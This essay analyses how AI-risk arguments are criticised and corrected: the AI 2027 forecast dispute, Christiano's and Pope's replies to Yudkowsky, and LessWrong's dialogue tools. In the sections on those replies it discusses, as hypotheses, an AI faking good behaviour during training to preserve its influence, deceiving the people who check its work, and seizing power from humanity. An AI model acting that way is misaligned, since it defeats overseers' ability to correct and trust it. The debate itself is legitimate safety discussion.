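The authors were quicker to accept that one of their public graphs was misleading. It showed AI time horizons rising along a smooth curve towards 2027, but the model hadn't generated that curve. The caption said each doubling got 15% easier, although the model used 10%, and the last data point was at 30 minutes when it should have been at 15. Lifland told titotal that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. However, Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, another author of *AI 2027*, had both shared versions of the graph as new AI systems came out and said the results seemed to fit their prediction.

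After titotal complained, Lifland compared the graph with simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the story does, and agreed that it wasn't representative. Months later the authors also found a bug in the code behind the graph. They still think titotal exaggerated the problem. The graph showed higher horizons for 2025 than a typical run of the model did, so they say the new results would have supported them even more if compared with the model's real curve. That may be true, but people who judged the model by how well the graph's line fitted the points were relying on a line the model hadn't produced.

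titotal made a mistake of his own over RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR uses to compare AI systems with human experts. The authors' second method starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on it. They fitted a curve to past scores to estimate this date, but the simulation used their personal estimates instead. titotal wrote that they had left these estimates out of their summary and called this the clearest falsehood in the write-up. In fact they were in a table in the RE-Bench section. He had shown Lifland a draft, but the accusation stayed in. After the authors pointed out the mistake, he added a correction with an apology and kept the milder complaint that the text implied the fitted curve fed into the simulation. The authors agreed that this wasn't fully clear and reworded it. They denied misrepresenting anything.

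Accusing a text of being false takes more checking than complaining that it is unclear. There was little to gain from the accusation here, because the complaint about clarity was enough to get the text changed.

### What the authors accepted

| titotal's objection | The authors' answer | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Run backwards, the research speedup contradicts the authors' own estimates | Passed over in June 2025, accepted in December | Added a note about the bug, and rebuilt this part in the next model |
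| An argument about release delays points to slower growth, not faster | Accepted in June | Removed the argument |
| The public graph doesn't come from the model | Accepted, but they thought it mattered less than he did | Corrected a data point by July, and later published a revised graph with clearer text |
| The RE-Bench curve doesn't feed into the simulation | Accepted that the text was unclear | Reworded it, and dropped RE-Bench from the next model |
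| The "exponential" case also accelerates once AI speeds up research | Accepted as a problem of wording | Added a qualification in December |
| The write-up looks more rigorous than it is | Mostly rejected | Added a disclaimer in December |
| The starting horizon should have error bars | Plausible, but with little effect on the result | No change reported |
| The model has too many parameters for 11 data points | Rejected, because the extra factors matter | Kept most of them |
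| Infinity arrives on the same date whatever the starting horizon | Rejected, because the doubling time should change too | Kept the formula |
| The accelerating curve has too much weight | Rejected, and they would now give it more | Kept it, with each doubling typically taking 8% less time |

The objection about release delays is the clearest correction. The authors had taken companies' releasing new systems sooner after training as a sign that progress was accelerating. But shrinking delays bring public release dates closer together, which makes progress look faster than it was. Accounting for this should have lowered their estimate of growth, and they withdrew the argument after titotal explained the problem.

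The authors mostly accepted objections that titotal could prove from their own code, graphs or stated estimates, and mostly rejected those that depended on how much evidence a forecast needs. The disclaimer falls between the two. In June, Lifland hesitated to add one because he feared readers outside the forum would conclude that the forecast was useless, though he admitted he might be rationalizing his earlier choice. In December, the authors added a statement that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

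The authors had also paid another critic, Peter Johnson, for finding problems. After they fixed everything the two critics had found and made a few small improvements of their own, Lifland's median in the simpler method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. As the authors had claimed, 2027 was still plausible at 30%, but a delay of more than two years would be a large change for someone choosing a career on the assumption that 2027 was the most likely date.

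The critique's title called the models "bad", which drew attention to the wrong question, so the forecasters spent part of their response arguing that the mistakes didn't add up to a bad model. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, was grateful for the critique's substance but objected to the word "bad". He also thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

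It was less clear what titotal wanted readers to do instead. He advised them to make plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty, and declined to offer a model of his own. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter asked which less shoddy model to use for decisions. Another replied that titotal was instead arguing that the work behind *AI 2027* shouldn't persuade anyone not already convinced. A reply post, *The practical value of flawed models*, praised titotal's technical work but defended using imperfect models.

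### What the later models kept

On 31 December 2025 the authors published a new model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It predicts that coding will be fully automated three to five years later than the old model did. They attribute most of this change to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, the part of the old model that had failed titotal's backward test. They say that his feedback influenced their later work indirectly as well as through the nine-month fix, but they don't say how much of the three-to-five-year change is due to him.

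The new model starts its simulations in 2012, so anyone can compare its early years with what happened. It still includes the accelerating curve, though users can switch to a constant doubling time. Lifland sets his personal forecast later than the model's, partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He did the same with the old model and thinks the corrections proved him right.

By August 2026, the argument about infinity mattered less to the forecast. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) combines three ways of estimating when AI will automate coding. According to the update, faster-than-exponential growth is much less important in the estimate based on how much AI speeds up coders than it is with time horizons. The update also estimates that events have been moving at about 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. But people are still interested in the old question, and AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast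 interview with Lifland from the same month, discusses when time horizons become infinite.

### What an author can do, and how long it takes

An author who receives a correction can edit the text, add a dated note, retract the claim, write a counter-post or say nothing. Over six months, *AI 2027* used all of these responses except complete silence.

A quiet edit is the quickest way to correct an error, but it makes critics' work harder. Lifland's updated forecast appeared on the website on 8 June 2025, after titotal had written most of his post, so he had to add a section about the new version and link to an archived copy of the old one. Lifland apologized for not announcing the update.

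Dated notes avoid this problem, and the authors used them for their corrections in December. The note about the bug explains what the code should have done, works through an example and gives the effect as nine months. But a correction that changes a headline number should appear next to that number, because someone who reads only the top of the page won't see the note. The main table there still lists the original April result of 2027, followed by Lifland's May update.

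Retraction makes sense if the conclusion no longer holds. The authors withdrew one argument but stood by the forecast because they thought 2027 was still plausible. A counter-post gives an author room to explain such a decision, but it takes time to write. In the meantime, the author can post a short comment to tell readers that a counter-post is coming and which points they already accept.

| Event | Date | Days after the critique |
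|---|---|---|
| The authors publish the model | 1 April 2025 | 79 days before |
| titotal publishes the critique | 19 June 2025 | 0 |
| Lifland replies, accepts several points and offers $500 | 19 June 2025 | 0 |
| The website's graph has the corrected data point | By July 2025 | At most 42 |
| The website explains that 2027 was the most likely year, not the median | 22 November 2025 | 156 |
| The authors publish their full response and date-marked corrections | December 2025 | 165–195 |
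| The authors publish the new model | 31 December 2025 | 195 |

titotal posted the critique on the Effective Altruism Forum at 13:35, and Lifland's reply followed at 18:22. He could answer in under five hours largely because he had already seen a draft. The most important correction took about six months, so a quick acknowledgement doesn't mean that the author has finished checking, and a critic should return to any point it skips.

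These authors were unusually easy to correct. They had published their code, offered to pay people who found mistakes, and answered titotal's questions before he posted. A critic can't expect correction to be as easy with an author who has done none of this.

### Who sees the correction

Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks, according to its authors, and a video about the scenario had millions of views by June. The critique scored 286 points on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Lifland's first reply scored 92. Votes don't show how many people read a post, but the critique would have needed an exceptionally large readership for a forum post to reach most of the website's visitors. The authors say that the scenario went viral but the timelines model didn't. Many visitors probably never opened the technical forecast, so fewer than a million people needed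 this correction.

The misleading graph had reached more people than the model, because Kokotajlo had shared versions of it on Twitter and Alexander had shared them on his blog. People who saw it there had no particular reason to check the website for a corrected one.

The links between the documents also help the critique's readers more than the forecast's. titotal added a link to Lifland's first reply near the top of his critique, and Lifland later edited that reply to link to the full response, so someone who starts with the critique can easily find both. The original forecast's note about the bug doesn't mention titotal, so someone who starts there learns that the code was wrong but not that a critic had objected to much else.

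## Answering a whole position with a reply post

titotal could prove that the forecast had a bug because its authors had published their code. A critic who sets out to answer a whole position usually has nothing to run. Yudkowsky's case for expecting catastrophe, for example, consists of dozens of claims, and the critic has to judge which of them he relies on most. If the critic chooses badly, Yudkowsky can accept every point in the reply and keep his conclusion.

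The effect of a refutation also depends on how the claims fit together. Suppose someone lists ten independent obstacles to aligning AI and gives each a 20% chance of being fatal. The chance that at least one is fatal is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A critic who fully refutes one obstacle lowers that to 87%. If the argument is instead a chain of ten steps that must all hold, each 90% likely given the steps before it, the conclusion has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. A critic who lowers one step from 90% to 10% brings that down to 4%. So a critic should first work out whether the other side needs all of its claims to be true or only one.

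### Nineteen agreements

Christiano's 2022 reply to "AGI Ruin", *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, is a numbered list like the original and, by his own account, copies its rambling style. It lists 19 agreements and then 27 disagreements, most of which he stated without argument.

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky on a lot that people outside the field would dispute. He thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He doubts that people will agree about the danger before it arrives. He expects that once AI has a large impact, the world will become unrecognizable within years, and possibly months. He also accepts a technical point that matters a great deal to Yudkowsky: an AI trained to maximize a reward won't necessarily want the reward, and a capable enough AI with almost any aims would behave well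 in training to preserve its influence.

One reader of Christiano and Yudkowsky's 2021 debates had been unsure why their disagreement mattered, since both seemed to think alignment was very hard and to differ mainly about what the world would look like shortly before the end. Christiano's list makes the difference easier to find. He and Yudkowsky agree that AI could take over and that nobody has a plan likely to work as it stands. They disagree about how much researchers can learn in time and how confident anyone should be that those researchers will fail.

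Christiano said he began with the agreements partly so that nobody would think he was arguing that everything was fine. One commenter instead thought he was more pessimistic than he was, and would have guessed that he put the risk between 30% and 90%. Christiano put the risk of losing control to AI in this way at about 20%, but he gave that figure only in the comments. Stating it near the top of the post would have prevented the misunderstanding.

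Agreement between two opponents can also make a claim look better supported than it is. Both men expected governments to respond badly even if everyone recognized the risk, and Christiano said COVID had made him less hopeful. A commenter who agreed with much of the reply disagreed with both of them on this point. The commenter said that some governments had handled COVID quite competently, so improving governments' response to AI might be one of the best opportunities available.

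### Learning before the first critical try

Christiano's first disagreement splits one of Yudkowsky's main claims into two that he says Yudkowsky switches between: "you have to get alignment right on the first 'critical' try", and nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano accepts the first but rejects the second, because researchers can already build small models of alignment failures and have standards, not yet met, for understanding the inside of AI systems. He thinks the real trouble is that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it. In his view, this makes the institutional problem much harder without adding much to the scientific one.

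Two commenters defended views close to Yudkowsky's. One said that until an AI could win a fight with humanity, researchers would have only analogies to the systems that worried them, and that the analogies might fail just when an AI became able to win. The other thought that even perfect use of earlier experiments might prevent only the really embarrassing failures.

Later in his list, Christiano answers the first commenter. He says developers train AI systems continuously as the systems' abilities increase, so no method has to survive a sudden jump from low intelligence to high. He also disputes Yudkowsky's argument that a deceptive AI would hide every other problem until it was too late. He argues that researchers can study deception itself in advance. If they fail to solve it, the other problems won't matter, and if they succeed, they can then study the rest.

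Listing agreements was most useful here, because it turned an argument about whether humanity is doomed into one about how closely the first dangerous AI systems will resemble the ones just before them. But the disagreement has narrowed only if Yudkowsky also accepts that this is the question.

### AI that helps with alignment

One commenter thought a different disagreement, the seventh, explained many of the others. Yudkowsky expects AI to become catastrophically dangerous before it is much use for alignment research. Christiano expects AI systems to suggest ideas and find flaws in them well before they can double the pace of AI research. He thinks that by the time they can double it, they should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He accepts that this doesn't solve the problem but thinks it defeats the argument that self-improving AI would quickly leave human researchers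 behind.

Another commenter objected that AI speeds up the work people know how to direct it at. Developers can direct it at raising a program's test score, because they can measure the score. They know much less about how to direct it at alignment, where it is hard to say what counts as progress.

In his nineteenth disagreement, Christiano argues that people can check an AI's research even when they couldn't have produced it, because in almost every field "verification is much, much easier than generation". He gave no examples in the post, and a reader asked for five or ten, along with any counterexamples. One commenter replied that in most fields the hard part is knowing which questions to ask, so checking an expert's work takes expertise too. Another brought up Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years before anyone refuted it. Unlike Kempe,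 an AI might be trying to fool the people checking its work.

Christiano may still be right about most research, but these objections show that a claim as strong as "virtually every domain" needed support, especially when he was criticizing Yudkowsky for overconfidence. A critic with 27 disagreements can't argue for them all, but should argue for the ones that the others depend on.

It is hard to tell from the post which ones those are. Near the end, Christiano says that his last two points, and most of the others, aren't part of his central hopes for solving alignment. A reader writing for the site's yearly Review sorted Christiano's disagreements into the speed of takeoff, the prospects for aligning AI with methods like today's, and how people should argue about these questions. That grouping is fair, but Christiano was in a better position to sort them, and he could have marked the five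 that would change his 20% most if he turned out to be wrong.

### What Yudkowsky answered

Yudkowsky took part in the comments. One reader had written a private list of disagreements with "AGI Ruin" and was pleased to find that it largely matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!" and wondered whether people were afraid to disagree with him until someone like Christiano did it first.

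Several people told Yudkowsky that they were keeping their ideas to themselves, partly because of his manner. One said that when a community's leader writes a long, angry post about other people's useless ideas, most readers conclude that they shouldn't share their own. Others gave more ordinary reasons, such as being new to the subject or doubting that a reply would do any good. In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky had taken the fact that nobody else had written such a list as a sign that others were unlikely to contribute. But if people who could write a good answer don't publish it, the absence of published lists isn't much evidence about what they can do.

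Another commenter told Yudkowsky that "AGI Ruin" had made alignment seem easier, the opposite of the effect he wanted. The commenter had expected an alarming post from him and was relieved that it contained no new kind of obstacle.

The clearest correction came from a commenter who agreed with nearly everything else in Christiano's post. Christiano had written that AI systems would make human work on alignment obsolete well before they had a superhuman understanding of much of the world. The commenter pointed out that "obsolete" was a very high bar if he meant it literally. Christiano replied, "I agree that my claim is incorrect", and marked the phrase in his post as retracted. He still expected AI to contribute a great deal, and the commenter agreed, so the exchange ended after three messages.

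The exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky restated their disagreements but did not resolve them. Christiano had labelled his "Mostly stated without argument", and Yudkowsky's question about private lists did not change them. The post was still useful to other people. A moderator curated it because Yudkowsky's views "do not reflect a consensus" and his list had received immense attention. During the yearly Review, a reader reported still showing the post to newcomers who thought the whole debate was between a united "safety" camp and the optimists.

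### Positions that rest on intuition

Quoting a claim and rebutting it doesn't work when someone's confidence comes mostly from judgement. Christiano thought this was true of much of "AGI Ruin". He said Yudkowsky raised good considerations and made clear arguments, but asserted much stronger conclusions than the arguments supported. Christiano argued that if years of thinking about AI had given Yudkowsky better intuitions, Yudkowsky should be able to make better predictions than people without them. He offered to make predictions of his own on any question Yudkowsky thought would show this.

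He compared the situation to two mathematicians who disagree about whether a theorem is true. Both may have excellent intuitions from years of proving similar theorems, but they settle the matter by looking for a proof. He thought Yudkowsky should likewise put his arguments in a form that others could attack.

Ngo, who had debated Yudkowsky the year before, went further in the comments. Yudkowsky had often told him how hard these ideas were to explain, but Ngo thought that someone who understood them well enough to be so confident would have found it easier. Another commenter objected that experts can be right about things they can't put into words, and that their confidence should depend on how often they are right rather than how easily they persuade people. Ngo accepted that this was a judgement call. Christiano agreed that intuition could justify high confidence, but said it still had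 to lead to predictions about something.

The objection is a good one for Yudkowsky's own beliefs, but it doesn't help his readers, who can't inspect his intuitions and have only his arguments and his record. A critic of a position like this can say which conclusions lack a written argument and ask for one, or ask for a prediction. If the critic instead refutes an argument the author never gave, the author can reply that the critic has misunderstood.

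### Pope on evolution

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, wrote a more detailed reply in "My Objections to 'We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky'" (2023). Yudkowsky had argued on the *Bankless* podcast that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope, who put the chance of doom at around 5%, went through the interview in order and answered the claims he disagreed with. He chose this format because optimists had a reputation for attacking the conclusion without engaging with the arguments.

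The evolution analogy was one of his main targets. Yudkowsky often points out that evolution selected people for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success at passing on their genes, yet people don't want that for its own sake. They use contraception, and they love ice cream, which has more sugar, salt and fat than anything their ancestors could find. Yudkowsky infers that an AI may likewise want something quite different from what its training selected for.

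Pope answered that evolution and AI training act on different things. He distinguished three levels of any learning system:

| Level | What it does | In people | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Sets how learning works | Genome | Training code |
| Middle | Stores knowledge and habits | Connections between neurons | Weights, the numbers that training adjusts |
| Bottom | Applies them to the situation at hand | Activity in the neurons | Activations, the numbers the system computes from each input |

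Evolution acts on the top level. It can change how people learn, but each generation has to learn again what the last one learned. Training an AI changes the middle level directly. Pope also said that evolution couldn't have made our ancestors value genetic fitness, because they had no such concept, whereas an AI will learn about human values during training.

Pope then argued that comparing ancient and modern people makes AI look less predictable than it is. Developers worry about how one trained system will behave in a new situation after release. Someone who grows up with ice cream has learned from different surroundings than an ancient hunter did, so Pope would expect those two people to differ more than a single system would from one situation to the next.

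When people eat ice cream, their inborn reward circuits respond, and they want to eat it again. Pope's lesson was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He admitted that this isn't easy, since developers often use learned reward functions that they don't fully understand. He added much of this explanation after publication, because comments persuaded him that the argument needed it.

Christiano had also called natural selection a weak analogy. He preferred animal breeding, because breeders choose the traits they want. He thought people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would probably stay that way across the range of current human behaviour, but that the breeding might fail far outside that range. A commenter who agreed with most of his post was unsure what even this kind of breeding would produce.

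Pope's objection to the analogy is strong, but a defender of Yudkowsky could accept all of it and still be worried. Christiano also rejects the analogy, yet he thinks that AI systems with many different aims could behave well throughout training. Developers might never reward such a system for a bad action, because it might not take one until it could do so safely. Neither Pope nor Christiano thinks training produces minds that want to maximize their reward, so they don't disagree about that.

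Even so, if Yudkowsky is nearly certain of doom partly because of the analogy with evolution, he should be somewhat less certain without it.

### The same argument about one item

A thread under Christiano's post made more progress on a related question by discussing only the nineteenth item of "AGI Ruin". In that item, Yudkowsky says that nobody knows how to train an AI to care about particular things in the world rather than its own inputs and rewards. A commenter pointed to humans and asked, if it is so hard to make a mind care about reality, "how does the genome do it millions of times each day?"

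Someone replied that this addressed only part of the item, because human genes don't have a designer who wants people to value a particular thing, whereas AI developers do want something in particular. The first commenter said that human values are still fairly predictable, since parents don't wonder whether their child will grow up to care about dogs or door hinges.

The other side then "basically" agreed, but denied that this solved the problem. Humans are evidence that a mind can come to care about the outside world, and even about predictable kinds of things in it, but not that a designer can choose what a mind will care about, which is probably what AI developers need. The disagreement narrowed because two people were taking turns on one item, which let them say which part of an objection they accepted. Pope's post covers over a dozen topics, so anyone answering it has to find the one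 that matters before they can do the same.

Pope's post did get a correction, again from the critic himself. He had argued that people don't enjoy predicting what they are about to see, or they would sit in dark rooms. Two readers made him reconsider, and he added a note saying that he had overclaimed "a bit". He said that people may well learn to dislike unpredictable surroundings, but he still thought it was rare for anyone to care much about how accurately they predict what they see.

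### "They don't engage with my cruxes"

The LessWrong team introduced dialogues in *Announcing Dialogues* and invited people to suggest topics in the comments. One commenter, apparently Habryka since a reply referred to him by name, offered to discuss Pope's critiques. He said he had been "bouncing off" them. He thought they made "some locally valid points" but didn't "really engage with any of my cruxes", although he felt they were supposed to answer people with views like his.

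By that account, Pope's reply led to another restatement. Habryka accepted some of the points and said his view had not changed. But anyone defending a large position can say the same about any critic. The defender knows which beliefs matter most, while the critic has to guess. The defender might also decide which ones matter after seeing which ones the critic has weakened.

Readers can check this complaint by seeing whether the defender names the missing argument and whether it was in print before the criticism. Christiano had made the same complaint about Yudkowsky, and his version passes. He said that "AGI Ruin" didn't engage with the most serious hopes for solving alignment. For example, Yudkowsky had dismissed the idea of training an AI on millions of safer tasks and then asking it to build nanotechnology. Christiano said developers were more likely to train AI systems on small tasks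 and combine them in large projects, with many people involved at first. He also said a report by his own research centre described at least ten difficulties as serious as Yudkowsky's, and he listed them in a footnote. Readers can look these up and decide whether Yudkowsky missed them.

Habryka's comment was an invitation to talk, so it would be unfair to expect a full argument, but it didn't name his cruxes, and readers can't check his complaint from the comment alone. The person who replied to him under *Announcing Dialogues* was more specific about a similar view. This person thinks nearly all recent results concern minds below human level, which makes them "a very interesting distraction" from what happens once something is smarter than people.

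If that is Habryka's crux too, Pope did address it, though someone could find his arguments unconvincing. Early in his post, Pope argued that new ways of making AI more capable have usually worked well with existing ways of aligning it, and said he expected this to continue. He also argued that powerful AI systems will probably resemble each other and people more than Yudkowsky thinks, because developers have few workable training methods and train mostly on human writing.

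Another check is to ask what evidence would count for or against the position. A reader who summarized Pope's post section by section concluded that Yudkowsky feared AI systems unlike today's, while Pope was arguing that current systems lacked the features Yudkowsky feared. The reader wondered why Yudkowsky would see progress in current systems as a sign that the dangerous kind was getting closer. Someone who dismisses reassuring results because they come from weak systems should be just as careful with alarming results from the same systems. If no result from weak systems could count either way, a critic can only argue about whether stronger systems will be different, so the reply should start there.

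The defender can also say what the "locally valid points" changed in their own position. Habryka could have said that he no longer used the evolution analogy, or that he had never relied on it. Pope's readers would have learned more from either answer than from the complaint. Habryka did offer to spend five to ten hours on a dialogue with someone who had written good posts or done other work he knew of, and he said he would be excited to discuss the critiques with someone who thought he should take them more seriously.

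## Holding a written dialogue on the site

Habryka made his offer in the comments under the announcement of dialogues, which LessWrong introduced in October 2023. Someone who argues this way can ask an opponent what their cruxes are, which the author of a reply post has to guess. Following the advice in *Announcing Dialogues*, Tom would invite Nadia to discuss her monitor like this:

1. Ask her privately whether she would like to, and whether they can publish the result. Some people will only spend hours on a conversation if something public may come of it.
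2. Click "New Dialogue", type a title and add her name. She gets a notification, and the draft appears among her own.
3. Open with a position or a question. Habryka suggests summarizing a past disagreement if the two people know each other well, and asking questions if they don't.
4. Write in the shared editor, where each of them can see what the other is typing. Tom can start answering a paragraph that Nadia hasn't finished, as long as he lets her post it first.
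5. Tidy up. Tom can change his own messages freely, but if he edits or cuts one of Nadia's, she sees the change as a suggestion that she can accept or reject.
6. Agree to publish after three or four substantial exchanges, and continue afterwards if there is more to discuss.

Habryka has had the best results when both people write at the same time, because each can respond to the other's doubts as they appear on the screen. If they write at different times, neither should leave the other waiting more than a day without saying when they will reply or that they no longer want to finish. Participants can also discuss practical matters in the dialogue, such as having to leave for dinner, and delete those messages later.

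Publishing early keeps the conversation from growing huge and lets both people find out whether anyone is interested before they spend more time on it. Readers can subscribe to new replies, and each new reply returns the dialogue to a list on the front page. However, the two people are then arguing in front of an audience, which may make it harder to admit a mistake. It helps to agree about publication before starting, because on the Effective Altruism Forum's version of the tool any participant can publish the finished text.

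The announcement's main argument for dialogues was that explaining something to one particular person is easier than explaining it to everyone. Readers also get the kind of detail they normally hear only by listening in on a conversation. One user asked whether dialogues earned too little karma for the effort, but someone who had written several replied that each had taken much less time than almost any of his posts.

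Two other users disliked having only a single line of messages and wanted a conversation that could split into branches and join up again. If Tom makes five points and Nadia answers each one, either the messages grow very long or some points get lost. Without branches, participants can keep several arguments going by quoting the sentence they are answering, but this gives readers a lot of repeated text.

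### A feature first called "Debates"

The team had announced an earlier version on 1 April 2023. In *“Debates”*, Ruby (2023) explained that the MIRI conversations had inspired it, and that moving those from a chat server into LessWrong's editor had been laborious. People could debate in private and edit the text before publishing it, or argue live while readers commented.

The feature was real, but some readers thought it was a joke because of the date. The first debate added to that impression, since it was between two AI systems, GPT-4 and Claude+, which had exchanged wedding vows by the end. One user was shocked to find a working button for subscribing to the debate. Six months later, the team opened a similar feature to everyone and called it "Dialogues".

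Before the wedding, Ruby had asked Claude+ to defend a proposal for supervising advanced AI by having AI systems argue in front of human judges. Within four minutes of its opening statement, Claude+ had agreed that the method wasn't enough by itself and called GPT-4's arguments "very persuasive". Ruby found this suspicious. A reader who tried two more debates with GPT-4 said that both ended with one side arguing "A, nevertheless B" and the other "B, nevertheless A". Ruby had assigned the positions, so these apparent concessions didn't involve anyone changing a view they held.

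One commenter objected to debates because they thought the format would split people into camps, make them want to win, and encourage readers to confuse winning with being right. They thought a comment thread would be better. A supporter of the feature agreed that "debate" was the wrong word, because the feature was meant to reduce that sort of competition. The supporter described it as a public conversation between people who had signed up in advance, in which readers couldn't vote on individual messages and turn it into a popularity contest. Someone suggested "dialogue", and the supporter was convinced. The critic then said that the name had bothered them more than the mechanism, though they still thought the name mattered.

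Another commenter defended competition, arguing that people trying to win will look hard for evidence, and wanted debaters assigned sides at random so that nobody became too attached to one. That could produce a good list of arguments, but it wouldn't show what would change the mind of someone who really holds the view.

### Finding someone to talk to

It is hard to find a willing partner for a dialogue, so the team tried to help with a feature called Dialogue Matching. In *New LessWrong feature*, Bird Concept (2023) compared dialogues to hallway conversations at conferences, which one organizer had told him were often more valuable than the talks. He suspected that many important conversations weren't happening simply because nobody had arranged them.

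Each user had a page listing the people whose posts and comments they had upvoted most over the previous 18 months. It also showed how often the user had agreed with each person, what that person usually commented on, and which of their posts the user had read recently. The user ticked the names of people they might want to talk to. Nobody could see these ticks unless two people had ticked each other. Both then filled in a short form about topics and format, and the site created a draft with suggestions for what to do next. Most of the suggested topics came from a poll nine days earlier, in which people had voted on the disagreements they wanted to see debated and given their own views on them.

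One user asked why the design started with people rather than topics. They suggested a public list of questions, where users could choose partners from others interested in the same question. This seems better for settling disagreements. A user who ticks the people they upvote most will tend to pick writers they admire, and may have no particular disagreement with them. The poll could reveal a disagreement, but only after the two had matched.

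Private ticks also discouraged some people from using the feature. One user said they would talk to almost anyone who had a topic, but had none themselves, so they didn't want to tick anyone. At least one other user was in the same position. If Tom ticks such a person, nothing happens, but if he wrote to them, "I think your number is wrong, can we discuss it?", they would probably agree. The first user suggested adding a stronger level of interest, so that two people would match if both were at least interested and one was enthusiastic.

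Another user called the secrecy a mistake. In their experience, the only reason not to message someone was the worry that a notification might annoy the recipient, yet the site sent a notification anyway, without showing who had ticked them or why. They hoped nobody had wanted to discuss anything important with them, because the discussion probably wasn't going to happen. Someone else said they would never contact their top matches, who knew so much more than they did, for fear of distracting them from alignment research.

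Events may have worked better. *Online Dialogues Party* (2023) invited people to an online gathering on 5 November, where they would list topics together and then choose conversations from the list. Its host had recently run a similar in-person event for 10 to 15 people that produced six dialogues. If each dialogue had two participants and nobody joined more than one, nearly everyone there took part. They had already decided to spend an afternoon writing dialogues, so a website couldn't expect the same rate from ordinary visitors. But the event began with topics, and everyone was free at the same time.

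### How many people used it, and for what

Most readers apparently never learned how to start a dialogue. According to the prediction market page *In the 2024 LessWrong survey, what percentage of respondents will know how…*, only 20% of people who took the 2023 survey said they knew how, although the LessWrong team had promoted the feature heavily. *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024) reports 558 responses, so the 20% is about 110 people if everyone answered that question.

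This number may be unreliable. Screwtape's *2023 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2023) was not an official survey, although it included questions from a member of the site's team. It ran mostly in December 2023, when dialogues were about two months old. The question had the heading "Unknown features" but asked which features people did know how to use, and one respondent warned that anyone who skimmed it might tick the wrong ones.

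It is also hard to say how many dialogues people have published. The team had run about ten by the launch, but the site's *Dialogue (format)* tag doesn't help in counting later ones, because most of the conversations it collects are fiction. The button for starting a dialogue has moved. At launch it was in the user menu. In March 2024 a user reported finding it on other people's profile pages, and according to a later comment it is on a separate page for dialogues. The Effective Altruism Forum adopted the tool on 21 November 2023 for a week of arguments about where to donate, and warned that it might remove the feature if few people used it.

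Someone discussing the earlier announcement had suggested labelling dialogues as collaboration, debate or explanation. The announcement in October linked to five examples, and their titles suggest that the team mostly had explanation and collaboration in mind:

| Example at launch | Participants | What the title suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Bloom on choosing alignment over biology | Joseph Bloom, with one team member | An interview, and labelled as one |
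| Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience | Kwa and three other researchers, with two team members | An interview about what happened |
| Navigating an ecosystem that might or might not be bad for the world | Two team members | Joint thinking |
| What is the optimal frontier for due diligence? | Two team members | Joint thinking |
| Feedback loops, deliberate practice and transfer learning | Two team members | Joint thinking |

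None of these titles indicates a disagreement, though the dialogues may contain one. In the comments under the announcement, several people similarly offered to interview others or help them get their thoughts out, and others listed subjects they were curious about. Two later dialogues on the tag's page are also hard to classify by title. In one, which scored 113 points, Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. The other, "After Alignment", is between Roger Dearnaley and Seth Herd and scored 17. Few readers seem to have wanted the second one, though the participants may have learned a lot from it.

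### Three forecasts for the same event

The best-known disagreement in this format is *AI Timelines*, by Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, which appeared in November 2023. Habryka invited three people who had each spent at least hundreds of hours considering when AI would transform the world. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, and had written a long report on the subject. Daniel Kokotajlo was at OpenAI and later became the lead author of *AI 2027*. Ege Erdil was at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI. They wrote together for three hours.

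Habryka gave Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil two questions precise enough to show that they really disagreed. The main one was when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the jobs people currently do entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. Erdil was also much less certain. He gave a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance of more than 175. The other question was when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023.

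Habryka opened by asking each of them to guess which of their own beliefs the other two would disagree with most. This is a good first question because it makes people look for cruxes before they start defending their views. Kokotajlo answered that he didn't yet understand Erdil's views well enough to say, but he had a lot to say about Cotra's.

### What separated Cotra from Kokotajlo

Cotra and Kokotajlo used the same kind of model. It estimates how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI system, allowing for better algorithms, and then estimates when companies will have that much. Kokotajlo's estimate of the computing power needed was hundreds or thousands of times lower than Cotra's. He put less weight on comparisons with the human brain, and he thought training on huge numbers of very short tasks, plus a few long ones, would be enough.

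Cotra replied that she now agreed with him about both. She still expected more delay than he did, because AI systems were bad at learning something new from a few examples and at coping with strange inputs. She also said the products she had naively pictured for 2021 had only arrived in 2023. She thought getting a technology to work in practice took a lot of tedious effort, which the participants called "schlep".

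Kokotajlo conceded this last point, writing, "you are right about this, and I was wrong". He had assumed that at least one company would take the fastest route to powerful AI as soon as it could see one. But he thought the mistake accounted for only a few years of delay, and he kept his median at 2027.

Cotra and Kokotajlo agreed that their remaining difference was one of degree. She put a 25% chance on the kind of future he expected, and he put about 50% on it. She said such a gap is hard to argue about because it amounts to one bit of evidence that one of them has seen and the other hasn't. The exact figure is about 1.6 bits, since moving from 25% to 50% takes evidence three times as likely if Kokotajlo was right as if he was wrong. She is still right that the gap is hard to argue about, because a difference that small could come from dozens of minor impressions, too many for either of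 them to list in an afternoon.

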